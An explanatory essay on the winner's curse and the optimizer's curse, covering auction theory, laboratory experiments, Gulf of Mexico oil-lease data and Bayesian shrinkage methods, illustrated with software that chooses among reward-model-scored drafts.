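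*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default when developers optimize an AI system very hard, because the conditions for a milder outcome are narrow. Its argument is about training, which can apply far more selection than a choice among a few finished answers. When the choice is among a few answers, unequal noise seems the more immediate concern, because normal errors and a handful of rivals were enough to lose most of the value in the example with the standard letter.

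## How the winner's curse arises in an auction

The software in the earlier example compares four scores and picks the highest. A company bidding for a drilling lease in a sealed auction knows only its own estimate when it sets its bid. If it wins, it learns that the other companies probably valued the tract less, but by then it has committed its money.

### Why winning is evidence of an overestimate

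The winner's curse arises in common-value auctions, where all the bidders are estimating the same value. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and that value varies between bidders. EconPort's *Winner's Curse*, an entry in an online economics handbook, uses property buyers as an example. A buyer who only wants to enjoy owning the property, and knows what that is worth to them, hasn't overpaid as long as the price is lower, whatever anyone else offered. An investor who plans to resell it should worry if several other buyers weren't willing to pay as much, because they were all estimating the same future market price. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, point out that most auctions have elements of both. For example, a bidder may want to hang a painting on the wall and also hope to resell it. Economists usually treat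 oil leases as purely common-value.

If companies with higher estimates bid more, the winner usually has the highest estimate, which is too high on average even when every estimate is unbiased. Winning is therefore evidence that the company overestimated the tract's value.

A bidder can take this evidence into account before the auction. Its estimate affects its profit only if its bid wins, because a losing bidder pays nothing and gets nothing. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, therefore advise bidders to ask what they could conclude about the item if their bid were the highest, and to lower the bid accordingly. They add that a bidder should do this however small its chance of winning. The advice assumes that the rivals' bids depend on their estimates. If the rivals chose their bids at random, a bidder would learn nothing about the tract from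 beating them.

### How much to allow for winning

Kagel and Levin, economists who ran many auction experiments, used a model that makes the size of this allowance easy to calculate. The true value of the item is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range. Each of n bidders receives an estimate, called a signal, that is equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of the true value. The bidders know ε but not one another's signals. They bid in a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which bids are secret and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid.

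Suppose ε is $30 million and a company's signal is $100 million. If the company ignores its rivals, it knows only that the tract is worth between $70 million and $130 million, so its best guess is $100 million.

If four companies bid, their signals fall at random within an interval $60 million wide, centred on the true value. The four signals divide this interval into five gaps, each $12 million long on average. The highest signal is one gap below the top of the interval, so on average it is $18 million above the true value. Because every true value in the range was equally likely beforehand, a company whose $100 million signal is the highest of the four can subtract the same $18 million, which means the tract is worth $82 million on average.

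With seven companies there are eight gaps of $7.5 million each. The highest signal is then $22.5 million too high on average, and a winning signal of $100 million implies a value of $77.5 million. In general,

average value when x is the highest of n signals = x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

### The correction for selection and the strategic discount

If all four companies bid their signals minus $18 million, the winner only breaks even on average. Kagel and Levin explain that a bidder would bid lower because the auctions it loses by doing so would have earned it nothing on average, and it makes a profit on the ones it still wins.

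How much lower the bid should be depends on the other bidders. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only their own. Robert Wilson first found one for this kind of auction in 1977. In Kagel and Levin's model, if bidders care only about their average profit, the equilibrium bid is approximately x − ε, which here is $70 million. The exact formula adds a term that matters mainly near the bottom of the range of possible values. With four bidders and a tract that can't be worth less than $10 million, it would raise the bid by about $0.2 million.

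To check the equilibrium, suppose the three rivals all bid their signals minus $30 million, and the company considers raising its bid from $70 million to $71 million. It already wins about one auction in four and would pay $1 million more each time, which costs it $0.25 million per auction on average. It would also win about one more auction in 60, by narrowly beating a rival with almost the same signal. The tract is worth about $85 million on average in those auctions, because a second high signal suggests a higher value. The company would earn about $15 million each time, or $0.25 million per auction, which offsets the cost.

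The $30 million reduction therefore has two parts. The correction for selection lowers the estimate to the tract's average value when the company wins, and the strategic discount gives the company its profit. The figures in this table are in millions of dollars and assume a signal of $100 million.

| Bidders | Correction for selection | Average value if the signal is highest | Strategic discount | Approximate equilibrium bid |
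|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.0 | 82.0 | 12.0 | 70 |
| 7 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 7.5 | 70 |
| 20 | 27.1 | 72.9 | 2.9 | 70 |
| 51 | 28.8 | 71.2 | 1.2 | 70 |

As more companies bid, the highest signal tends to be further above the true value, so the correction grows. The runner-up's signal also tends to be closer to the highest, so the winner can't keep as much profit. Thaler describes these as two forces that pull the bid in opposite directions. In this model they cancel almost exactly, so the bid hardly changes.

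A company with more rivals still needs to be more cautious about what the tract is worth. Suppose all the companies know that winners tend to overestimate, so each bids $20 million less than its signal. With four bidders, a company that wins with a bid of $80 million makes $2 million on average. With seven, it loses $2.5 million on average with the same bid. Thaler recounts that Capen, Clapp and Campbell said a company should feel ill after winning a tract against 50 others.

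In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding lower doesn't reduce the price the winner pays, so bidders lower their bids only to guard against the winner's curse. With the same signal of $100 million, the equilibrium bid is $85 million with four bidders and about $78.6 million with seven.

Bazerman and Samuelson expected real bidders to overlook this. People facing many rivals may well reason that they must bid closer to their own estimate to have any chance of winning, so they raise their bids just when they should lower them most to correct for selection.

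An open auction gives bidders some of the missing evidence while they can still act on it. In the version that Kagel and Levin analyse, the price rises steadily and bidders who drop out can't return. Suppose the four signals are $64, $76, $88 and $100 million. In equilibrium, the company with the lowest signal drops out at $64 million, which reveals its signal to the others. Each remaining company stays in until the price reaches the midpoint between that signal and its own, which is its best estimate of the tract's value if its own signal is the highest. The second company leaves at $70 million and the third at $76 million, so the last one pays $76 million. It values the tract at $82 million and expects a profit of $6 million, half what it would expect in the sealed auction.

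### What people mean by "winner's curse"

Numbers make it easier to tell apart Thaler's two versions of the curse, losing money and falling short of expectations. The next table, also in millions of dollars, again has four bidders and a winning signal of $100 million. It assumes that all four bidders reduce their signals by the same amount.

| Winning bid | Average profit | Profit expected by a bidder who trusts the signal | Shortfall |
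|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −8 | 10 | 18 |
| 80 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 70 | 12 | 30 | 18 |

A company that bids $90 million loses money on average, which is the strong version of the winner's curse. One that bids $80 million makes a small profit on average, but is disappointed if it expected $20 million. A company that bids $70 million because it has allowed for selection makes $12 million on average, as it expected.

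Kagel and Levin use "winner's curse" to mean a systematic failure to allow for selection: "you win, you lose money, and you curse." They regret that many economists, particularly theorists, use it instead for the gap between the naive estimate and the estimate conditional on winning, which is $18 million in every row of the table. The theorists are usually describing bidders who have fully allowed for this gap. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) make the same complaint but grant that the gap can measure adverse selection, the tendency to win when the item is worth less than one's estimate suggested.

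Thaler writes that the winner's curse can't occur if all the bidders are rational. That is true if the curse means losing money on average or being disappointed on average. But the gap theorists describe, between the winning estimate and the true value, remains however well everyone bids. This meaning is also the closest to the overstatement in the optimizer's curse, because it leaves out what the winner paid.

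Bazerman and Samuelson also distinguish an objective curse from a subjective one. A buyer who hoped to get something for 85 percent of its worth may be unhappy to have paid 92 percent, despite getting a bargain. Another may knowingly overpay without regret because they valued winning itself.

### A seller who knows more than the buyer

Even without rival bidders, a buyer should lower its estimate when a better-informed seller accepts its offer. Samuelson and Bazerman published a problem of this kind in 1985, which Thaler reproduces. Company A must decide how much to offer for Company T, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Under its present management, T is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share, and it would be worth 50 percent more than that amount under A's management. A must make its offer before the result of the project is known. T will know the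 result when it decides, and will accept any offer at least equal to its value under its present management.

A price between $50 and $75 a share seems to benefit both sides, because T is worth an average of $50 a share to its present owners and $75 to A.

But suppose A offers $60. T accepts only if it is worth $60 or less under its present management. When it accepts, it is therefore worth $30 on average under that management and $45 to A, which is $15 less than A paid. For any offer B up to $100, T's average value to A if it accepts is 1.5 × B/2, or three-quarters of B, so A loses a quarter of its offer on average. A's best offer is therefore nothing, even though T would always be worth more in A's hands. An offer would be profitable on average only if A could more than double T's value.

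A loses money only because T knows the result before deciding. If T also had to decide before learning the result, and accepted any offer above its average value of $50, A could offer $60 and gain $15 a share on average. In the actual problem, acceptance is like winning an auction in that it is more likely when the prize is worth less. Charness and Levin connect the problem to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, where sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers don't.

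The effect can occur without a seller who knows anything or makes a choice. In Charness and Levin's version, a person makes a bid and then picks one of 100 face-down cards. If the bid is at least the value on the card, the person pays the bid and receives 150 percent of the card's value. Otherwise nothing happens, so a $60 bid excludes every card worth more than $60. The arithmetic is the same as in the takeover.

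### How the two curses differ

The optimizer's curse can occur without competing bidders, but part of its arithmetic is the same as the auction's. If four companies estimate the value of one tract, with errors of up to $30 million, the highest estimate is $18 million too high on average. The average error is the same for the highest estimate when a single company evaluates four equally valuable tracts with independent errors of the same kind.

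In an auction, all the bidders are estimating the value of the same prize. If a company's signal of $100 million is the highest of seven, the six lower signals are evidence that the tract is worth less than that. The correction therefore depends on the number of bidders. In the normal model of the four drafts, the number of rivals didn't matter, because their scores were about other drafts, and the correction only moved a score toward the average draft. A sole bidder in Kagel and Levin's model would have no reason to mark down a signal of $100 million, because every value near it was equally likely to begin with.

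The two curses also affect the choice differently. Smith and Winkler's decision maker can miss a better option. In a pure common-value auction, the tract is worth the same to every company, so no other winner would have been better. The harm comes from overpaying, and a company that would lose money at its own bid would have done better to bid less or stay out. When software sends the best-scored draft, no price rises with the winning score.

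The price also depends on the rivals' bids. If every bidder takes an extra $10 million off its bid, the same company wins and saves $10 million, but a company that does so alone loses auctions it would otherwise have won. According to Kagel and Levin, some economists therefore had a simpler explanation for the oil companies' talk of a winner's curse, which was that the companies could have been trying to get competitors to bid less.

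An oil company can suffer from both curses in the same sale. If it estimates the value of twenty tracts and bids only on the five that look best, it has probably picked some that it overestimated, even before any rival bids. Of those five, it will tend to win the ones that the other companies valued less. A correction based only on the number of rival bidders would not account for the company's own choice of the five tracts.

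## What bidders do in experiments and in oil-lease sales

Economists have run auctions in which only they know what the prize is worth, to test whether people lower their bids enough to allow for selection.

### Jars of coins and paper clips

Bazerman and Samuelson ran the first of these experiments with 419 MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University. Each class took part in four sealed-bid auctions for jars that were each worth $8, a value the students had to guess. The jars held 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips that counted as four cents each, and 400 small ones that counted as two cents each. Students wrote down an estimate of each jar's value as well as a bid, and the closest estimate in each auction earned $2. The researchers told them the size of their bidding group, which ranged from 4 to 26, and revealed no results until all four auctions were over.

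The winning bid averaged $10.01 for a jar worth $8.00, an average loss of $2.01, even though the average estimate was only $5.13, which should have protected the winners. If the jars had been worth $5.13, so that the estimates were right on average, the same bids would have meant an average loss of $4.88.

The typical student didn't overbid. Bazerman and Samuelson's regressions imply an average bid of less than $4. Students bid about 53 cents more for every extra dollar in their own estimate, but only 3 cents less for every extra dollar of uncertainty about it, and the number of rivals had no measurable effect on their bids. But the average winning bid rose about 18 cents with each additional bidder, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who bids far too much.

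The $10.01 is an average of 48 calculated winning bids, not actual ones. For each auction, the researchers averaged the highest bid over every group of the stated size that they could have formed from the class. A handful of grossly inflated bids had a large effect on the results, and in 22 of the 48 auctions the average highest bid was below $8. The students also had no chance to learn from a loss.

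### Auctions with feedback

Kagel, Levin and their colleagues gave bidders that chance in auctions that followed the model described earlier. After every auction, the bidders saw all the bids, all the signals and the true value. Each bidder started with some cash, usually about $10, and had to stop bidding if losses used it up.

In *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989) studied first-time participants, who played two or three practice rounds before the auctions began. In the first nine auctions of each of 11 sessions, the winner lost $2.57 on average, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90. Winners lost money on average in ten of the 11 sessions, and about 40 percent of the participants went bankrupt.

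Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, studied bidders who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment. These bidders made money against two or three rivals but not against five or six. The last column of the table gives the share of winning bids that exceeded the prize's average value to the bidder with the highest signal.

| Bidders | Average profit | Equilibrium profit | Winning bids above break-even |
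|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | −$2.57 | $1.90 | 82% |
| Experienced, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| Experienced, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

Thaler gives different figures for the larger groups, a loss of $0.88 against a predicted profit of $4.68. His figures and those in the table come from the same results, which Kagel and Levin reprint in their 2001 survey. The larger groups took part in five series of 11 to 26 auctions. Thaler's figures are plain averages of the five series. Those in the table are close to the averages with every auction weighted equally, which better measure the loss per auction.

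By either method, the loss is weak evidence on its own, because the $0.54 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero and one of the five series made a profit of $1.89 per auction. The comparison between small and large groups is more persuasive. Equilibrium profit would have been $2.66 lower in the larger groups, but actual profit was $4.86 lower, because people bid more aggressively when they had more rivals. In equilibrium they would have bid slightly less, if anything.

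Kagel and Levin also tried announcing the lowest signal before the bidding. In equilibrium this should raise the price, because it reduces the advantage of the bidder with the highest signal. In small groups the seller's revenue rose by 38 percent of the predicted increase. In larger groups it fell by $1.79 per auction instead of rising by the predicted $1.78. Apparently the most optimistic bidders had been overestimating the prize, and the low signal brought their estimates closer to its real value.

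### Were bidders risking someone else's money?

Experimenters can't easily collect money from participants who lose more than they were given. Hansen and Lott (1991), in a comment on the 1986 paper, argued that this might explain the high bids even if the bidders made no error of judgment. A bidder with almost no cash left keeps any profit from a high bid but doesn't bear the full loss, so bidding above the equilibrium can be sensible.

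Kagel and Levin replied with simulations of auctions with four and seven bidders, in which the signals lay within $30 of the true value. A bidder with a cash balance of at least $4.50 could not profit by departing from the equilibrium, and 48 of the 50 bidders in their experiments had always had at least that much. They also pointed out that limited liability should have the greatest effect in small groups, where a reckless bid is more likely to win, but their bidders were more aggressive in large groups.

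Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, tested the objection by nearly eliminating bankruptcy. Caltech undergraduates bid in groups of seven. They earned money in other auctions at the same time and agreed to work off any remaining debt at $10 an hour. Only one of them had to work, for about an hour. The winning buyers still lost money in 22 of 37 auctions, with average losses of $1.67 in one session and $3.60 in the other.

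In three more sessions the participants were sellers. Each had an item, and only the one who made the lowest offer sold it. A seller who asked too little got less than the item was worth, but nobody could go bankrupt. The winning seller would have done better to keep the item in 46 of 92 auctions. This is weaker evidence than the buyers' losses, because the average gain or loss per auction was at most about two cents.

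In a later experiment, Cox, Dinkin and Smith gave bidders a fresh balance before every auction, large enough to cover even very high bids. According to Kagel and Levin's survey, this made no significant difference to bidding across all the data. Excluding sessions distorted by people with negative balances, experienced bidders bid higher with the fresh balances, the opposite of what Hansen and Lott had predicted. However, participants were paid for only a few of these auctions and may have taken them less seriously.

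In experiments reported in *Common value auctions with default*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, people bid more aggressively when the rules let a winner default. Hansen and Lott were therefore right that limited liability encourages aggressive bidding, but the winner's curse also appears when bidders have almost no such incentive.

### Why bidders go wrong

Lind and Plott tested four models of bidding, and the equilibrium model fitted best, matching 25 of the 35 individual sets of bids better than the other models did. This was puzzling because winners don't lose money on average in equilibrium.

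Their regression suggests part of the answer. On average, buyers bid about $23 less than their signals. With seven bidders, the correction for selection was $22.50, so a bidder who made the average reduction and won with the highest signal would have roughly broken even. The average reduction was closer to the equilibrium reduction of about $30 than to the $8.60 or so that a bidder would have taken off to make a profit while overlooking selection. But the highest bid wins, and it probably comes from someone who had a high signal and also made a smaller reduction than average.

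Another explanation is that people only partly allow for selection, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin have made into a formal model. Kagel and Levin consider this promising, because bidders can make more than half of the equilibrium correction and still lose money. They are less convinced that people overbid for the thrill of winning, and cite an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman that they think rules out that explanation.

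More recent work suggests that failing to allow for selection isn't bidders' only mistake. *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022) reports four experiments with 360 students at New York University. In the first, groups of four bid for lottery tickets. Some groups knew the ticket's chance of winning, say 60 percent, and received signals about the size of the prize. The others knew the prize, say 60 credits, and received signals about the chance. If the signal is 50, either ticket is worth 30 credits on average, and the equilibrium bid is the same.

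When the prize was uncertain, people bid an average of 13.6 credits more than the ticket was worth based on their own signal. When the chance was uncertain, they bid about 3.8 credits less than it was worth, which was close to equilibrium. (Six credits were worth a dollar.) Of the 107 participants, Ngangoué and Schotter excluded 16 who had often bid more than a ticket could pay, most of them in the uncertain-chance groups. A substantial difference between the bids remained when these participants were included.

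Neglecting selection can't fully explain the first result, because someone who ignored it completely would still have no reason to bid more than the ticket seemed to be worth. When another group of students priced the same tickets with no rivals, they valued those with uncertain prizes at only 2.4 credits above their average payoff. In a third experiment, people's estimates of these tickets' value became inflated only in an auction setting. In the fourth, bidders for uncertain prizes expected their rivals to overbid, which discouraged them from bidding less. Helping them value the ticket reduced the overbidding.

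The bidders with uncertain chances may not have reasoned any better about winning. Winners in their auctions also lost money, about 10 credits on average compared with 24 in the other auctions. The typical bid was near equilibrium, but the winners' bids weren't typical, as with Lind and Plott's buyers. Winning also gave these bidders little evidence about their signals. It raised the chance that a bidder had the highest signal from 24 to 28 percent, compared with an increase from 19 to 36 percent in the uncertain-prize auctions.

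Even when bidders overpay, the prize can still go to the bidder who values it most. Goeree and Offerman (2002), in *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, ran auctions in which the prize was worth more to some bidders than to others. Some participants suffered the winner's curse, but they weighed information about private and common values roughly as rational bidders would, and the auctions were almost as efficient as theory predicted.

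### Oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico

Capen, Clapp and Campbell believed that oil companies had overpaid for leases in the Gulf of Mexico. In 1983 Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen examined the results of 1,223 leases issued there between 1954 and 1969. Thaler reports that 62 percent were dry, 16 percent were productive but lost money, and only 22 percent were profitable. At a discount rate of 12.5 percent a year, the average lease lost $192,128. Returns were this low even though crude oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which the companies couldn't have foreseen.

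A lease counts as a loss in this calculation if it returned less than 12.5 percent a year, so it could still have made some money. Thaler therefore claims only that the figures are consistent with the milder version of the curse.

Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau reanalysed the same sales in 1987 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They used a discount rate of 5 percent after inflation and didn't assume that companies could anticipate the jump in oil prices. They calculated that the companies would have made profits even if the price of oil had only kept up with inflation. Mead and his colleagues' 12.5 percent rate applied to sums that included inflation, so it would be equivalent to the 5 percent rate if inflation were about 7 percent a year, and harder to meet if inflation were lower.

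However, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also found signs of overbidding. For each of 18 companies or consortia, which had made an average of 225 bids, they calculated how much it would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by the same number while its rivals' bids stayed the same. For 12 of the 18, the most profitable multiplier was below one. The median was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15, so Texaco would have earned the most by bidding 15% of what it did. Many companies would have earned hundreds of millions of dollars more with their most profitable multiplier.

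These multipliers depend on which tracts turned out to contain oil. Even a company that bid well could have a multiplier far from one if a few big discoveries or dry holes dominated its results. If each multiplier were independently as likely to be above one as below it, at least 12 of 18 would fall below one about 12 percent of the time. The low median makes overbidding more plausible, but the count alone doesn't establish it.

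Hendricks and his colleagues also found that average profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders. This could mean that companies failed to correct for selection, but Hendricks and his colleagues preferred another explanation. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so a company that had corrected properly for the usual number of rivals would still have bid too much on an unexpectedly popular tract.

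Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that companies earned higher returns on "drainage" tracts, which lie next to a known deposit, than on "wildcat" tracts, where nobody had drilled nearby. This was true both of companies that already leased the neighbouring tract and of outsiders, although theory predicts that outsiders should do worse on drainage tracts because the neighbours know more about them. Kagel and Levin suggest that public information about the nearby deposit corrected the bidders' overestimates, as the announced signal did in their larger groups. Alternatively, companies might have accepted lower returns on wildcat tracts because finding oil there would give them valuable knowledge about the surrounding tracts.

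Field data can't easily settle such questions, because researchers see the bids and eventually learn how much oil was found, but don't see the companies' estimates. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. The winners may have badly overestimated the value of those tracts, but some of the low bids may have come from companies hoping that nobody else would bid. An experimenter knows each bidder's signal and the true value, and so can tell these cases apart.

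### What people learn

Experience reduces losses, though not for everyone. Lind and Plott's two groups of buyers lost about $8 per auction in the first ten auctions and made between $3 and $5 per auction in the rest. In their longest session, where the bidders were sellers, the winner still lost out in eight of the last ten auctions.

Part of the apparent learning in Kagel and Levin's experiments was attrition. The 1989 paper attributes the return to profit both to experience and to the bankruptcy of the worst overbidders, who could no longer bid. Such bankruptcies can raise average profit even if no individual improves. Lind and Plott raised the opposite possibility, that bankruptcy removes people who have just learned from their losses and leaves those who have not yet lost money.

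Even very experienced bidders earned much less than the equilibrium profit. Kagel and Levin's survey describes one set of auctions in which signals were within $18 of the true value. Bidders in groups of four made an average of $3.37, compared with $6.77 in equilibrium, and those in groups of seven made $0.76, compared with $3.86.

What bidders learn in one setting also transfers poorly to others. In an encyclopedia entry, Kagel and Levin note that people who have learned to avoid the curse against three rivals fall into it again when they face six. Inexperienced bidders lose less in open auctions, but those who have done well in them don't then do better in sealed auctions. Bidders seem to learn how much to lower their bids in a particular setting without learning why they need to.

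Construction managers may have learned in the same way. Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin had some bid in laboratory auctions where the lowest offer won, as it does for building contracts. Thaler reports that they did no better or worse than students. Since a firm that regularly underestimated its costs would soon go out of business, the researchers concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade that they couldn't apply in the laboratory.

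The takeover problem, in which any positive offer loses money on average, was even harder to learn. In Samuelson and Bazerman's original experiment, more than 90 percent of people made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75 a share, whether or not real money was at stake. Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll later had 69 MBA students at Northwestern University repeat the problem 20 times for money. After each attempt, the students saw what the company was worth, whether it had accepted and how much they had gained or lost. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less, which took them eight attempts on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly over the last few attempts.

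These students got clearer feedback than an oil company does. They always learned the result of an offer at once, although a lucky profit on a single offer may have hidden the pattern. An oil company may wait years to find out what a lease is worth, and by then the people who set the bid may have moved to other jobs. Kagel and Levin's survey includes a story from a geologist at a major oil company in Houston. The bidding department began bidding so far below the geologists' estimates that the company won very few tracts. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates.

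## Shrinking the winner's score toward the average

The bidders and construction managers who learned to avoid losses had learned how much to subtract from their estimates in one setting, which didn't help them in another. Smith and Winkler proposed a method for calculating the right reduction in each case. Before seeing any scores, the decision maker writes down a prior distribution, which describes the average true value of such candidates and how widely their values vary. The decision maker also states how accurate each score is. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the scores to give a posterior distribution of each candidate's likely true value. The decision maker then ranks the candidates by the average of this distribution, called the posterior mean, instead of by score.

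When true values and errors are normal, the posterior mean is μ + r × (S − μ), the same formula as before. This is a form of shrinkage because it moves each score toward the average, and moves noisier scores further. If the average draft is worth 6.0 and the reliability is one half, the four drafts' scores of 8.0, 6.8, 4.9 and 4.3 become 7.0, 6.4, 5.45 and 5.15.

### Why the average disappointment is zero

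If the prior and the stated accuracy are both right, the chosen candidate is worth its posterior mean on average, whatever the shape of the distributions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof. Write M for a candidate's posterior mean. The scores determine which candidate has the highest M, and given those scores, that candidate's average true value is M by definition. Therefore, for any set of scores,

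average of [M(chosen) − T(chosen)] = M(chosen) − M(chosen) = 0.

Since the average is zero for every set of scores, it is zero overall. The estimate can still be too high in a single round. Draft A's posterior mean of 7.0, for example, is half a point above its true value of 6.5, but such errors cancel out over many letters.

The same post shows that choosing by posterior mean never does worse on average than choosing by raw score. Suppose that for some set of scores, candidate a has the highest posterior mean and candidate b has the highest raw score. Given those scores, a is worth M(a) on average and b is worth M(b), which can't be higher than M(a). This holds however b is picked, so no other way of choosing from the same scores can do better on average.

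Shrinkage makes each candidate's score biased in the sense used so far. Drafts that are really worth 8.0 get an average raw score of 8.0 but an average shrunken score of 7.0. Statisticians often justify shrinkage as accepting some bias in return for less variable estimates. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) argue in *The Significance Filter, the Winner’s Curse and the Need to Shrink* that shrinkage is needed to reduce the bias that comes from focusing on the most striking results.

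### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the scores are equally noisy and the candidates share one prior, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so the software still sends draft A. As Berman and colleagues point out, regret depends only on which option someone picks, so lowering the winner's estimate can't reduce it.

The lower estimate is still useful for other decisions. The company that sends any draft rated 7 or higher without human review could apply the same threshold to posterior means. A draft would then need a raw score of at least 8 to skip review.

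When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can reverse the ranking. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two candidates have the following scores.

| Candidate | Score | Standard deviation of the error | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 2.0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Precise | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The noisy candidate has the higher score, but the precise one has three times the expected value and a 79% chance of being better. The noisy candidate would need a score of 6.0 to match that expected value.

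In repeated choices between one noisy and one precise candidate of this kind, the higher raw score averages 1.00, but the candidate with that score is worth 0.32 on average. Choosing the candidate with the higher posterior mean gives an average value of 0.40, which is also what the decision maker expects, so the overstatement disappears. Someone who knew the true values would get 0.56 on average, so shrinkage recovers about a third of the value lost by choosing on raw scores.

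### Learning the prior from the candidates

The decision maker may not know how good the average candidate is. In a hierarchical model, this average has a prior distribution of its own. For example, some letters are harder to answer than others, so all the drafts for one letter may be worse than usual. Write m for the average draft over all letters, A for the variance of the average between letters, B for the variance of true values among drafts of the same letter, V for the variance of the errors, and S̄ for the average score of this letter's n drafts. The model first estimates the letter's own average, G, and then shrinks each score toward it:

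G = m + w × (S̄ − m), where w = A / (A + (B + V)/n)

posterior mean = G + r × (S − G), where r = B / (B + V).

Suppose m is 6.0, all three variances are 1, and the four drafts of a letter score 6.0, 4.8, 2.9 and 2.3. Their average is 4.0, so w is two-thirds and G is 4.67. The best draft has a posterior mean of 5.33. If it had been the only draft, its score of 6.0 would have matched the overall average and needed no correction. The three poor scores are evidence that the letter is hard and that the best draft was probably lucky.

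Empirical Bayes methods use the scores to estimate the prior itself. The best-known example comes from the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein, who published their estimator in 1961. The version that shrinks toward the group's average, for scores whose errors all have the same known variance V, is

estimate = S̄ + [1 − (n − 3) × V / Σ(S − S̄)²] × (S − S̄).

The sum runs over all n candidates. If the scores are hardly more spread out than errors alone would make them, the bracket is small and the formula pulls them far toward the average. With four or more candidates, the shrunken estimates have a smaller total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true values are.

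That guarantee applies to the candidates as a group and implies little about the winner. With three candidates, n − 3 is zero, so the formula doesn't shrink the scores at all. For the four drafts, with an error variance of 1, the term in brackets is 0.89, so draft A's estimate is 7.8, compared with 7.0 when the prior is known. If true values and errors are normally distributed, the formula removes on average (n − 3)/(n − 2) of the winner's overstatement, which is half with four candidates and seven-eighths with ten.

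Tweedie's formula corrects a score without first specifying a prior. It uses f(S), the distribution of scores among all candidates:

posterior mean = S + V × (slope of log f at S).

If scores just above 8.0 are rarer than scores just below it, the slope is negative and the formula lowers a score of 8.0. When true values and errors are both normal, the formula gives the same answer as before. For drafts with a mean of 6.0 and a total variance of 2, the slope at 8.0 is −1, so the estimate is 7.0. The formula also works for other distributions of true values, as long as the errors are normal.

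Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines the formula's merits and limits, assuming a large number of estimates. The winner's score lies where scores are sparsest, so the slope used in the formula is hardest to estimate there. Hayashi (2025) builds on Efron's method to avoid choosing a prior for the prior's own parameters, because that choice strongly affects the results of hierarchical models.

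Three or four candidates provide very little information about the prior. A simple way to estimate the variance of true values is to subtract the known error variance from the variance of the scores. If the true reliability is one half, the variance of four scores is below the error variance 32% of the time. The estimated reliability is then zero, and the method treats all four candidates as equally good. In another 11% of cases, the estimate is above 0.75. The estimate is zero 39% of the time with three candidates and about 1% with thirty.

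Even nine candidates may be too few. A reader's comment under Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box gives its exact contents, 50 coins. The other nine labels are off by the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and the highest of them is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45 coins, so the first box is the best. For the nine labels, the simple subtraction gives a reliability of 0.07 and an estimate of 49.4 coins for the box marked 60, which is just low enough to make the first box the choice. The James-Stein formula gives an estimate of 52.0 from the same labels, which leads to the wrong choice.

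These methods also require knowing how large the errors are, which the company can't estimate from four scores alone. It would do better to estimate both variances from its records, for example by having people carefully rate some of the thousands of drafts it has already scored.

### Dawid's selection paradox

In the normal model with a known prior, a draft's expected value given its score doesn't depend on how many rivals it beat. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994. A Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether someone chose the draft in advance or because of its score, but classical statistics requires an adjustment for the selection.

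Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated the result with simulated drug tests. In each of 1,000 runs, ten compounds had normally distributed true activities and noisy measurements with a reliability of 0.2. Senn took a random compound from each of 500 runs and the highest-scoring compound from each of the other 500. The selected compounds had higher scores, but true activity rose by about the same amount per extra point of score in both groups, 0.20 points for the selected compounds and 0.19 for the random ones.

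Selection doesn't change the mix of good and bad candidates at a given score, because it depends only on the scores. Among all candidates that score 8.0 against the same rivals, the selection rule keeps either all or none.

Whether a Bayesian estimate needs adjusting for selection depends on what varies from one case to the next. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, explain this with experiments at an online company. If the company tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones, the estimate of their effects needs no adjustment. If it tests a single change many times and looks only at the experiments that passed, the estimate does need one. García Rasines, in the lecture slides *Notes. Week 5*, describes the two cases as simulations. In the first, each new attempt draws a new true value and a new score.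 In the second, the true value stays the same while the simulation draws new scores until one passes.

The four drafts are like the different product changes. If the company had instead asked four reward models to rate one draft and kept only the highest rating, treating that rating as an ordinary score would make the posterior mean too high. The auction for a single oil tract is like this second case, so a bidder has to allow for the number of rivals.

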